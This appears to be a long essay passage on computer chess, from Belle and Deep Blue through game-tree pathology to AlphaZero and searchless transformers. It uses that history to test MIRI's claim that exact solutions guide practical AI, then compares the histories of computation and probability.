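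Chess 4.5 also used iterative deepening, which means searching one ply deep, then two plies, then three, and so on until time runs out. Each search shows which moves look best, and trying those first in the next search lets alpha-beta skip more branches. With good ordering, searching one ply deeper takes about √30, or 5.5, times as long, so all the shallower searches together add only about a fifth to the time for the final one.

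In 1976 Chess 4.5 won all five of its games against people in a lower section of a California tournament. Chess 4.6 won the world computer championship in 1977. The next year, the Scottish master David Levy played Chess 4.7 to settle a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won the match, but *Chess and Informatics* notes that the computer became the first to win a game against a master.

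Marsland describes a slower move away from selective search after Chess 4.0 than Ensmenger, who writes that programmers almost completely abandoned it. Chaos, a selective program, beat Chess 4.0 at the first world computer championship in 1974 and tied for first place in 1980. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, tied for second at the 1983 world championship in New York. Blitz at first discarded some moves at every position, but Marsland says "often the time saved was not worth the attendant risks". Its programmers switched to full-width search when they got access to a Cray supercomputer, and the new version, Cray Blitz, won the 1983 championship.

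In 1980 Chaos, a good selective program, tied with Belle, a full-width chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. Belle won the playoff convincingly, which Marsland calls perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. But this was a single playoff, and Belle had special hardware for generating moves and evaluating positions. Chaos might have done better on an equally fast machine, so the result can't be used to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the hardware.

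### Belle and the value of another ply

Thompson used Belle to measure the value of deeper search more directly. He played copies of the machine against each other with the same evaluation function but different search depths, so any consistent difference in results would come from the depth.

In the first experiment, which he published in 1982, each version played 20 games against one that searched a ply deeper. The depths ran from three to eight plies, so there were five matches and 100 games. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. In the second experiment, which Condon and Thompson published in 1983, six versions, searching from four to nine plies, all played each other. Each of the 15 pairs played 20 games, for a total of 300.

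Chess ratings put such results on a common scale. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. According to Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, an extra ply was worth 246 points on average in the first experiment and 217 in the second. Those leads correspond to scores of about 80% and 78%.

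The first experiment showed no decline in the gain from each extra ply, and the second showed at most a hint of one, although most people had expected the gains to shrink. Later experimenters used the same method with the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk and found average gains of 195 to 232 points per ply. Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained more from each ply than Hitech did.

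Heinz showed that the figures are less certain than they look. In the match between four and five plies, the deeper version scored 14½ out of 20, or 72.5%. With so few games, the standard error is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

which gives a 95% confidence range from about 53% to 92%. In rating points, the true advantage could be anywhere from 20 to 430. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments had enough games to measure the differences reliably or to detect diminishing returns. He thought it would take at least 1,000 games per match.

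He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, in matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each. Deeper search still helped, but by less and less. As the depths increased, the deeper version won a smaller share of its games and drew a larger share, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

Small matches make it hard to estimate exactly how much a ply adds to playing strength, but they are much less of a problem for showing that deeper search helps, since it helped on average in program after program. Two copies of the same program also share the same blind spots, so winning 80% of games against a shallower copy may not mean a 240-point rating gain against people.

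The exact solution guarantees perfect play for a search that reaches the end of every line, but it doesn't predict these results. Thompson had to play the games to find out whether a search of eight plies would beat one of seven.

Monty Newborn, who organized the early computer tournaments, had suggested that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, it requires about two and a half doublings of speed, so Newborn's rule gives roughly 250 points per ply, close to the average in Thompson's first experiment. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s, when Belle was searching about eight plies, that put a program searching 12 or 13 at world-championship level.

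### Endgame databases

Endgame databases contain the correct result for every possible position with a few pieces. They are Shannon's dictionary on a small scale, and a program fills them in by working backward from the end of the game:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which the player to move is in checkmate as lost. If a move leads out of the list, by a capture for example, look up the result in a smaller database.
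3. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

The program can also record the number of moves to checkmate, so that it wins as quickly as possible and defends for as long as possible.

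In the ending of king and rook against king, the three pieces can be placed in 64 × 63 × 62 ways. Either side may be to move, so there are 499,968 entries before the program removes illegal positions. The database shows that the side with the rook can always force mate within 16 moves. Torres y Quevedo's machine, which followed fixed rules for the same ending, sometimes took more than three times as long.

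The lists grow quickly as pieces are added. A single combination of five different pieces has about 1.8 billion entries, and with all 32 pieces the database would be Shannon's impossible dictionary. The calculation is the same for any number of pieces, but a computer can finish it only when there are few.

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed this kind of calculation for chess endings in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein carried it out for several of them in a thesis in 1970. Thompson computed many more, including queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Thompson's database and could not win within the fifty moves that the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

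Endgame databases are the clearest case of the exact solution being used in practice. Their values come from the rules of chess rather than an evaluation function. Unlike alpha-beta, they depend on knowing how the game ends.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were made a thousand times faster. The project's idea therefore came more from Belle's record than from Shannon's full search. Hsu and his colleagues first built Deep Thought, which won the world computer championship in 1989, and then moved to IBM.

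Each extra ply is usually estimated to multiply the search by about 5.5, so a thousandfold gain in speed is worth about four plies (5.5⁴ is 915). Belle searched about 160,000 positions per second to a depth of eight plies. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in 1997, about 800 times as many, according to the team's own description of the machine, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002). In a typical three-minute search it examined every line to a depth of about 12 plies, almost exactly the depth expected from Thompson's results.

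The speed came from 480 chess chips that Hsu designed, connected to an IBM computer with 30 processors. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and search the last few plies by itself, at more than two million positions per second. The main computer searched the first part of the tree and passed deeper positions to the chips. Together the chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions per second, but they were often idle. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors, because the result from one branch determines how much of the next branch needs searching.

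Even at this speed, Deep Blue would have needed about 130 years per move to search 12 plies without alpha-beta. With 30 legal moves per position, full minimax to that depth has about 5 × 10¹⁷ leaves. In three minutes, it could have finished about seven plies. Pruning therefore added about five plies, while being 800 times as fast as Belle added about four.

Deep Blue searched some lines more deeply than others. Its full-width search gave every move at least some attention, which guarded against simple mistakes. The program then extended lines in which one side had few good options. One rule, called a singular extension, applied when one move was much better than all the alternatives. The program gave a line credit for forcing moves of this sort and searched further once the line had enough credit. Some lines went far deeper than 12 plies. At the end of a line, the chips also continued through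 captures and some checks to avoid evaluating a position in the middle of an exchange.

Successful full-width programs drew on both of Shannon's strategies. They kept the type B idea of stopping only at quiet positions but rejected its filter for unpromising moves. Deep Blue also spent more time on forcing lines, as Shannon had wanted, but after a full-width search had covered every move.

The evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others involved several pieces, such as a rook's prospects on a file that might open later. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu say they created and adjusted most of the features by hand. Grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin, played against the machine and pointed out its mistakes. After an earlier version lost a match to Kasparov by four points to two in February 1996, the team designed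 a new chip, added many features and more than doubled the number of chips.

Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had checked by hand, and a summary of 700,000 games by strong players. When a position was not in the book, the program gave a bonus to moves that those players had often chosen with good results, and then searched as usual. It also had endgame databases of all positions with five or fewer pieces and some with six.

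In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in New York, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Kasparov was the reigning world champion, but his title was not at stake. In the last game Deep Blue sacrificed a knight on its eighth move, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. The sacrifice came from the opening book, so people had chosen it in advance. The endgame databases made little difference in any of the games.

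The six-game match showed that a practical algorithm could play at the level of the world champion, which is all the comparison with chess requires. The match was too short to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and its one-point margin could easily have gone the other way.

### Which parts came from the exact solution

The parts of Deep Blue differ in how much they owe to Shannon's full search:

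| Part | Connection to the exact solution |
|---|---|
| Minimax | The same rule, applied to estimates instead of final results |
| Alpha-beta pruning | Gives the same value as minimax on the tree it searches |
| Endgame databases | Carry out the exact backward calculation for a few pieces |
| Search extensions | None directly; they follow the way people concentrate on forcing moves |
| Evaluation function | None; an exact search does not need one |
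| Opening book | None; it comes from human games and preparation |
| Chess chips | None, though they are designed to run minimax quickly |
| Tuning | None; it depends on playing games and studying mistakes |

Most of the parts have little to do with the exact solution, but counting them is a poor way to measure its influence because they are only useful inside a minimax search. Minimax combines the evaluation function's estimates and gives the chips an algorithm to run. Without an evaluation function, however, minimax can't play the opening or the middle of a game. There is no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages, because each was necessary.

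The builders of chess programs needed minimax, but not the exact solution. Babbage already had a vague idea of looking ahead, but the builders also needed a way to combine the values of many lines when two players want opposite things. Minimax is such a method, and it can be stated for a tree that stops after four plies. Shannon explained the limited search by describing how chess players think. His type A program would have been no harder to write if he had left the paragraph on perfect play out of his paper.

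For minimax and alpha-beta, a defender of the guidance claim can reasonably reply that a search to the end of the game and a search to four plies use the same idea, so it makes no sense to ask which one programmers used. But this reply also weakens the claim, because it means the idea was available without any thought of unlimited computing power. Only the endgame databases needed values from the end of the game, and Deep Blue would probably have beaten Kasparov without them.

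The exact solution also did not help with the biggest practical decision, whether to use full-width or selective search. Shannon understood the full search as well as anyone, yet he preferred selective search, which he called type B. For several decades the best programs looked at every move, as a reader who took the full search as a model might have guessed. But they did so because of alpha-beta, faster computers and the difficulty of writing a reliable filter, none of which Shannon could have inferred from his paragraph about perfect play.

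### Chess and the direction of AI research

Ensmenger, a historian of computing, thinks minimax was good for chess programs and bad for AI research. Researchers often called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod made the comparison in 1965 to justify using expensive computer time on chess. Ensmenger takes the comparison seriously. The choice of fruit flies had favored some kinds of genetics over others, and he asks how the choice of chess affected AI research.

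Ensmenger gives several reasons for minimax's success. It was easy to program, and in 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes. Programmers could change the evaluation function without breaking the rest. The programs also got better whenever computers got faster, so researchers could report progress every year in a field where promises often went unmet. Ensmenger says performance rose linearly with computing power, but Newborn's rule and Thompson's experiments suggest slower growth, with each doubling of speed adding about the same number of rating points.

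Ensmenger argues that chess programs taught researchers little about intelligence. Only the evaluation function needed much knowledge of chess, and the rest was mechanical. People had hoped that a chess-playing machine would reveal how humans think, but Shannon's method let them build one without finding out. Ensmenger writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared". McCarthy made a similar complaint in 1997, when he compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if researchers had bred fruit flies for racing.

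*The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, from a workshop held in the year of Deep Blue's victory, also treats it as a loss that brute force reduced interest in selective programs. It cites research by Simon and William Chase, who found that people consider only a handful of plausible moves. Grandmasters are good at picking the right handful, and full-width programs did nothing to explain how they do it.

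Marsland sees the same history more favorably. He thinks chess forced AI researchers to accept brute-force search as an essential part of intelligent systems, and encouraged them to use search for planning and other problems. Public tournaments also gave them an objective test, and in his account almost every method that reputable AI experts proposed for chess had failed it. If he is right, researchers learned something general from chess, though not what they had hoped.

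Ensmenger's argument has two weak points. He often uses "minimax" to mean full-width search, but selective programs such as Bernstein's also used minimax, so the rule itself did not push researchers away from selective search. He also can't show what they would have discovered if they had worked on something else. His more persuasive point is that researchers wanted to understand machine intelligence, which nobody had defined well, and Shannon's method gave them a precise way to make progress on winning at chess instead.

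## Where approximating the exact solution fails, and chess programs since Deep Blue

An approximation of a correct method is not necessarily a good method. Deep Blue applied minimax to estimates instead of exact values and still beat the world champion, but in some games a program that searches deeper plays worse. Chess programmers learned only by experiment that this mostly doesn't happen in chess.

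### Soares's argument about approximations

In 2016 a reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project doubted that MIRI's work on logical self-reference would matter in practice, because real AI systems would rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped. Soares answered that heuristics approximating something unworkable probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, a way of building a problem that defeats a given method, is not specific to systems based on logic.

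For example, suppose a program predicts whether other programs will print "yes" or "no". Someone writes a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then prints the opposite of the prediction. The predictor gets this case wrong whether it works by proof or by rule of thumb. Soares is right that heuristics can't escape this kind of limit. But the same predictor could be right about nearly every program anyone cares about, so the flaw in the ideal doesn't show how badly the approximation will do.

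Soares argued only that approximations of a bad ideal tend to be bad. The plan to solve a problem with unlimited computing power and then scale the solution down also requires that approximations of a good ideal tend to be good. This doesn't follow from his argument, and researchers working on game-playing programs had found counterexamples more than 30 years earlier.

### Game-tree pathology

Around 1980 Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax to explain why deeper search helps. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he found to his surprise that the values minimax carried back up the tree were slightly less reliable than the original estimates. The computer scientist Dana Nau independently found the same effect and called it pathology.

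Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, made three main assumptions:

- The game has no draws, so one player or the other can force a win from every position.
- The tree is regular. Every position has the same number of moves, and wherever the choice matters, the same number of them are correct.
- The evaluation function makes errors with the same probabilities everywhere, and an error at one position is independent of errors at others.

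He proved that in nearly all such trees, with nearly any evaluation function, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper. A search that reaches the end of the game is the exception, and always finds a correct move.

In the simplest tree of this kind, each position has two moves. If the player to move is winning, one move keeps the win and the other loses. If that player is losing, both moves lose. Suppose White is to move in a winning position, and an evaluation function labels each position as won or lost for White and is right 90% of the time.

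With a one-ply search, the program evaluates the two resulting positions directly. Both labels are right 81% of the time. Another 18% of the time exactly one is wrong, so the two moves look equally good and the program guesses, and is right half the time. It therefore chooses correctly 81% + 9% = 90% of the time.

With a two-ply search, the program evaluates the positions after Black's replies:

1. After White's correct move, both replies leave White winning. Minimax rates the move as a win only if both labels are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
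2. After White's mistake, one reply wins for Black and the other throws the win away. Minimax rates the mistake as a win only if both positions look won for White, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
3. The correct move looks better than the mistake with a probability of 0.81 × 0.91, or about 74%. The moves look equal about 25% of the time, and half of those guesses are right.

The total is 86%, so searching another ply has made the program worse. The same calculation for deeper searches gives:

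| Search depth in plies | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

The two moves look equal 18% of the time at one ply but 48% of the time at six. Nau attributes the effect to these ties, which become more common as the search deepens and leave the program to choose a move by guessing.

A regular tree with independent errors is artificial, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for the effect in a game with actual rules, which Judea Pearl had invented to study search efficiency. The game starts with a board of randomly chosen ones and zeros. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second player does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square holds a one, whoever moved last wins. The natural evaluation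 function is the number of ones left on the board.

Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly when one move won and the other lost. With 15 moves left in the game, a one-ply search chose correctly 58.8% of the time, a ten-ply search 53.8% and a 13-ply search 50.1%. A 14-ply search always chose correctly, because it reached positions one move from the end, where the number of ones determines who can win.

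With only three moves left, a one-ply search was right 94.7% of the time, so the evaluation function was not getting worse toward the end of the game. The deeper searches did worse even though they used much better estimates.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Thompson's matches between copies of Belle, and the larger experiment with Fritz, showed that deeper search helps in chess. Nau thought one reason was that neighboring chess positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead is still a queen ahead after most moves, whereas in Pearl's game each half of the board is independent of the other.

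To test this, Nau changed how the board was filled but kept the rules and the evaluation function. He gave every move in the tree a random value of +1 or −1 and added up the values along each line of play. The final square held a one if the total was positive. Positions with a common history now had similar prospects. In simulations with 14 moves left, a one-ply search chose correctly 87.7% of the time and a 12-ply search 98.1%.

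Pearl found another possible reason, which Nau (1983) summarizes in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*. In one class of games, search avoids pathology only if the evaluation error falls by more than half with each additional ply. But the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early, at random points throughout the tree. Chess has such endings, since checkmate can come while most of the pieces are still on the board, and a search that reaches a checkmate gets an exact value.

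The number of legal moves also affects whether deeper search helps. Nau simulated Pearl's game with six moves left. Searching four plies instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 80.9% to 83.3% when each position had two legal moves, but lowered it from 61.9% to 56.5% when each had six. Chess has about 30, so it looks vulnerable to this problem. But in the version where neighboring positions were alike, deeper search helped at every number of moves Nau tested, which suggests that similarity can outweigh the number of moves.

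Nau also tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats estimates as probabilities. Suppose Black has two replies, and White has an estimated 60% chance of a winning position after each. Minimax values the position at 60%. But White is winning only if both replies fail, so if the two chances are independent, the right figure is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In Pearl's game, this rule avoided pathology and chose correctly more often than minimax. Where deeper search already helped, the two rules did about equally well. In 3,200 complete games against minimax, though, the new rule won only slightly more than half.

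The result is evidence against a simple version of the guidance claim. Minimax is the correct way to combine exact values, but a different rule can be better for combining estimates. The exact solution can't help a programmer choose between the two rules, because its values contain no errors.

Later researchers disagreed about how much explanation chess needed. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) presents a model in which estimates can be any real number, and finds that modelling their errors appropriately is enough to remove the pathology. On that view, the early models were pathological because they described evaluation functions badly. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined the explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). They concluded that pathology is worst when positions have many moves, neighboring positions differ greatly, and the evaluation function has few distinct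 values, according to Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024).

Nau and colleagues found situations in two chess endgames where looking further ahead made decisions worse, and wrote that the effect was "more common than has been thought". Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games in which deeper search usually helps probably contain parts of the game tree where it hurts.

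### Exact values have only three grades

Even if a program had every exact value, it could show only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Chess players also want to know how hard a win will be. Shannon noted that, in practice, a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player with an extra pawn may have a very difficult one. So he thought it right that his evaluation function had a more or less continuous range.

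Suppose White has two moves that both lead to a draw with best play. After the first, Black has 30 legal replies, and 29 of them hold the draw. After the second, only one of the 30 does. A Black player who moved at random would lose the draw one time in 30 after the first move and 29 times in 30 after the second. A good player would do much better, but would still find the second move harder to answer. Minimax values both moves at 0 because it assumes Black never makes a mistake.

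More computing power wouldn't help the program choose between the two moves. It needs information about the opponent, or a substitute such as the number of opponent replies that hold the draw. The exact solution maximizes the result White can guarantee, but a tournament player also wants to win games that a perfect opponent would draw.

Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep searches by the chess program Stockfish to evaluate positions 10 and 36 plies into a game, then calculated what share of the alternatives to a good move would change which side was winning. In 40–50% of the positions, the share was above 90%. They ignored draws and counted any positive evaluation, however small, as a win, so many of these reversals may have been slight changes in a roughly equal position.

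Walter Browne's trouble with queen against rook showed that the same limit applies to won positions. A database that counts the moves to checkmate gives more guidance, but the shortest win is not always the easiest for a person to find.

### AlphaZero

People built most of Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned its own by playing against itself. It began with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimated the result of the game and gave each legal move a probability. After each game, training adjusted the weights to bring the estimates closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the moves that a search ranked highly.

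AlphaZero's network learns from game results scored like Shannon's exact values, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But it learns an average over many games between imperfect players. If the program wins 40% of games from a certain kind of position, draws 50% and loses 10%, the average is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Two positions that are both theoretical draws can therefore get different values if one is harder for players like AlphaZero to defend.

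AlphaZero also searches differently from Deep Blue. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to the tree one at a time. In the standard version that Nguyen and Ramanujan describe, each round has three steps:

1. Follow moves down the tree to a new position. At each point, take the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus, *c* × √(log *N* / *n*). *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of visits to the position after the move, and *c* sets how much the program explores.
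2. Estimate the value of the new position.
3. Include that estimate in the average of every position on the way back up.

On the opponent's turn, the program reverses the values, so the search follows moves that are good for the opponent. AlphaZero gets its estimates from the network and also uses the network's move probabilities to decide which moves to explore.

The average comes close to the minimax value when a search concentrates on the best replies. In the earlier example tree, White's move A allowed replies worth 1, 4 and 6, so its minimax value was 1. Suppose the search has visited the first reply 98 times and each of the others once. The average is (98 × 1 + 4 + 6) / 100 = 1.08. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the standard version of this search finds the best move if it runs for long enough.

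A program that stops early has no such guarantee. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that in one family of artificial games, a longer search can make worse decisions even if the evaluation function is perfect. Their proof needs an extreme setting. For a search of 1,000 positions, *c* must be above about 8,500, while programmers commonly use values near 1. In experiments, they also found that longer searches made worse decisions across a range of their artificial games, but they didn't show that this happens in AlphaZero.

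In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a tournament to measure how much tree search contributes, with 400 games between each pair of programs. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, each with and without tree search. Without it, a program played the move its network rated highest.

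| Program | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
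| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. These comparisons mostly isolate the effect of search because each uses the same network with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between different engines, because the engines were trained differently and received different information about earlier moves.

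Learning produced the larger change in how people build chess programs. Shannon wrote only one paragraph about it, on adjusting the evaluation function based on past games. AlphaZero's training follows the same general idea but goes much further, because people no longer have to list the features. Shannon's paragraph on perfect play doesn't explain how to do this.

### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

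Stockfish 16, which Ruoss and colleagues called the strongest chess engine of the time, kept more of the older design. It searches with minimax and alpha-beta pruning, but a neural network evaluates positions. Yu Nasu introduced this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. Because a move changes only a few squares, the program can update part of the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to use in a search through millions of positions.

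The network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish, which used rules of thumb that people had written. Human chess knowledge therefore still affects its play through the training data.

Stockfish is good evidence for a limited form of the guidance claim. A learned evaluation function replaced the handwritten one, but the program still uses minimax and alpha-beta to combine estimates.

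### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could play chess well without searching. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the player's chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates. At 0.05 seconds each, they would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

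They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. To play, it predicts the winning chances for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without ever generating the opponent's replies.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, since most positions in a new game are new, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles were in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games, while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

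The network was also much weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from. With the same time limit as in the training data, Stockfish was 412 points stronger in the tournament, which gives the network an expected score of about 9% against it. Larger networks did better, but the researchers couldn't tell whether size alone would be enough to match Stockfish.

This program chooses moves without a minimax rule, but its training data came from an engine that uses one. The network learned to approximate the results of searches done before the game. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned from text, is a clearer case of playing without being taught to search. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against programs, far below the chess networks.

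The transformer also ran into the three-grade problem. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In one game, a small version of the network passed up a mate in three for a mate in five because both were in the highest category. When it had several winning moves, it could switch between plans without finishing any, and it sometimes drew or lost.

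A perfect player could choose freely among winning moves, since the fifty-move rule would eventually force progress. An imperfect player has a small chance of a mistake on every move, so delay is dangerous. To prevent delay, when the program and Stockfish both rated the program's top five moves as more than 99% certain to win, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

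A network that doesn't search explicitly might still use future moves in its internal calculations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's move-proposing network without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board.

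They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They ran the network on the changed position, copied its internal numbers for a single square into the run on the original position, and measured how far the network's odds for the correct move fell. In one layer, copying the numbers for the square of the third ply lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the changed square, lowered them by 0.55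 on average.

They also found a component that often passes information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. Setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the third ply from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

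This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in these puzzles. The tests followed one best line and did not show the network comparing lines or assigning each player the best reply, so they are not evidence that it uses minimax. The researchers also chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead and did not claim that the network uses it in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. This is closer to a search, though how far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead. A network may therefore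 contain a useful procedure but not always act on its result.

Leela's developers didn't program look-ahead into its network, but the network learned to propose moves by imitating the choices of a hand-written tree search. These experiments can't distinguish what the network developed independently from what it learned by imitating that search.

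## Whether exact solutions usually come first in other fields

Chess is one game, so its history can't establish that exact solutions usually come first. Soares's other examples in *MIRI’s Approach* are Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation and Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. He claims that such foundations can come decades early, but only "when we put sufficient effort into it". This condition makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on too little effort. But anyone can check the dates in his examples and in fields he did not choose.

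### Computation

In 1936 Church and Turing independently gave exact definitions of what a person or machine can calculate by following fixed rules. They needed these definitions to answer the German mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given statement in formal logic is provable. Both showed that no such method exists. Turing's definition was an imaginary machine that moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules.

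Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Modern computers work similarly, holding the program in memory like any other data. The first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, ran in 1945, and a small machine in Manchester first ran a program from electronic memory in 1948. As Soares says, the theory came about ten years before the machines.

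The builders of the first computers may not have needed Turing's 1936 paper. The German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a programmable machine in 1941 to save engineers from tedious calculations, apparently without knowing about the paper. Historians disagree about how much it influenced the Americans who designed ENIAC's successors. Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine a century before the paper, and the United States used punched-card machines to count its 1890 census. Turing based his definition of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which was already a common job.

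The theory also doesn't provide an unbounded solution to any particular task. Its best-known results, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, are about what no program can do. These results are useful to programmers, but nobody built the first computers by scaling down a brute-force method.

### Probability

Soares calls probability a particularly good analogy for MIRI's work. In his account, people who tried to formalize uncertainty ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years, until Kolmogorov and others put the subject on firm foundations. Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933.

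*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes a more orderly history. Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. From this definition De Moivre derived rules for adding the probabilities of events that can't both happen and for multiplying to get the probability that two events both happen. The definition and rules remained the foundations of probability for two hundred years.

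People used probabilities throughout that time. In 1762 the Equitable, a London company, began selling life insurance at premiums based on mortality tables, and by the early nineteenth century astronomers were using probability to combine imperfect observations. British statisticians spent little time on the basic theory before moving on to errors of observation. The most theoretical works that Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, recommended to his students were a few textbooks.

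Probability theory also had paradoxes, including one that Joseph Bertrand devised in the late nineteenth century. There are three boxes with two coins each. One has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each kind. You pick a box at random, take out a coin without looking at the other, and find that it is gold. The probability that the other coin is also gold is 2/3, because you were equally likely to draw any of the three gold coins, and two of them share a box with another gold coin. The answer can seem to be 1/2 because two boxes could have produced a gold coin, and only one of them has a second.

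Anyone who counted coins instead of boxes could already get this answer from De Moivre's rules. Still, Shafer and Vovk list the confusion over Bertrand's paradoxes as one source of dissatisfaction with the classical theory, so Soares's account has some basis.

The new axioms mattered most for infinite collections of events. Suppose you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this takes exactly *n* tosses is 1/2^*n*, and

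1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so heads should eventually come up with probability 1. De Moivre's addition rule covers only a finite list of possibilities. Émile Borel extended it to infinite lists in 1909, and in 1937 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet said that all the elements of the modern axioms were in place from then on. Kolmogorov's achievement, in his view, was to bring them together and take responsibility for saying that nothing else was needed. Shafer and Vovk agree that the work was a synthesis. They regret that many students see it as "a sudden brilliant triumph over confusion and chaos".

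Kolmogorov's axioms therefore came at least 170 years after probability had become useful. Many of the tools Soares mentions don't need the axioms. A Bayes net, which represents how uncertain quantities depend on one another, requires only De Moivre's two rules if it has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Methods for quantities that vary randomly in continuous time do rely on Kolmogorov's axioms.

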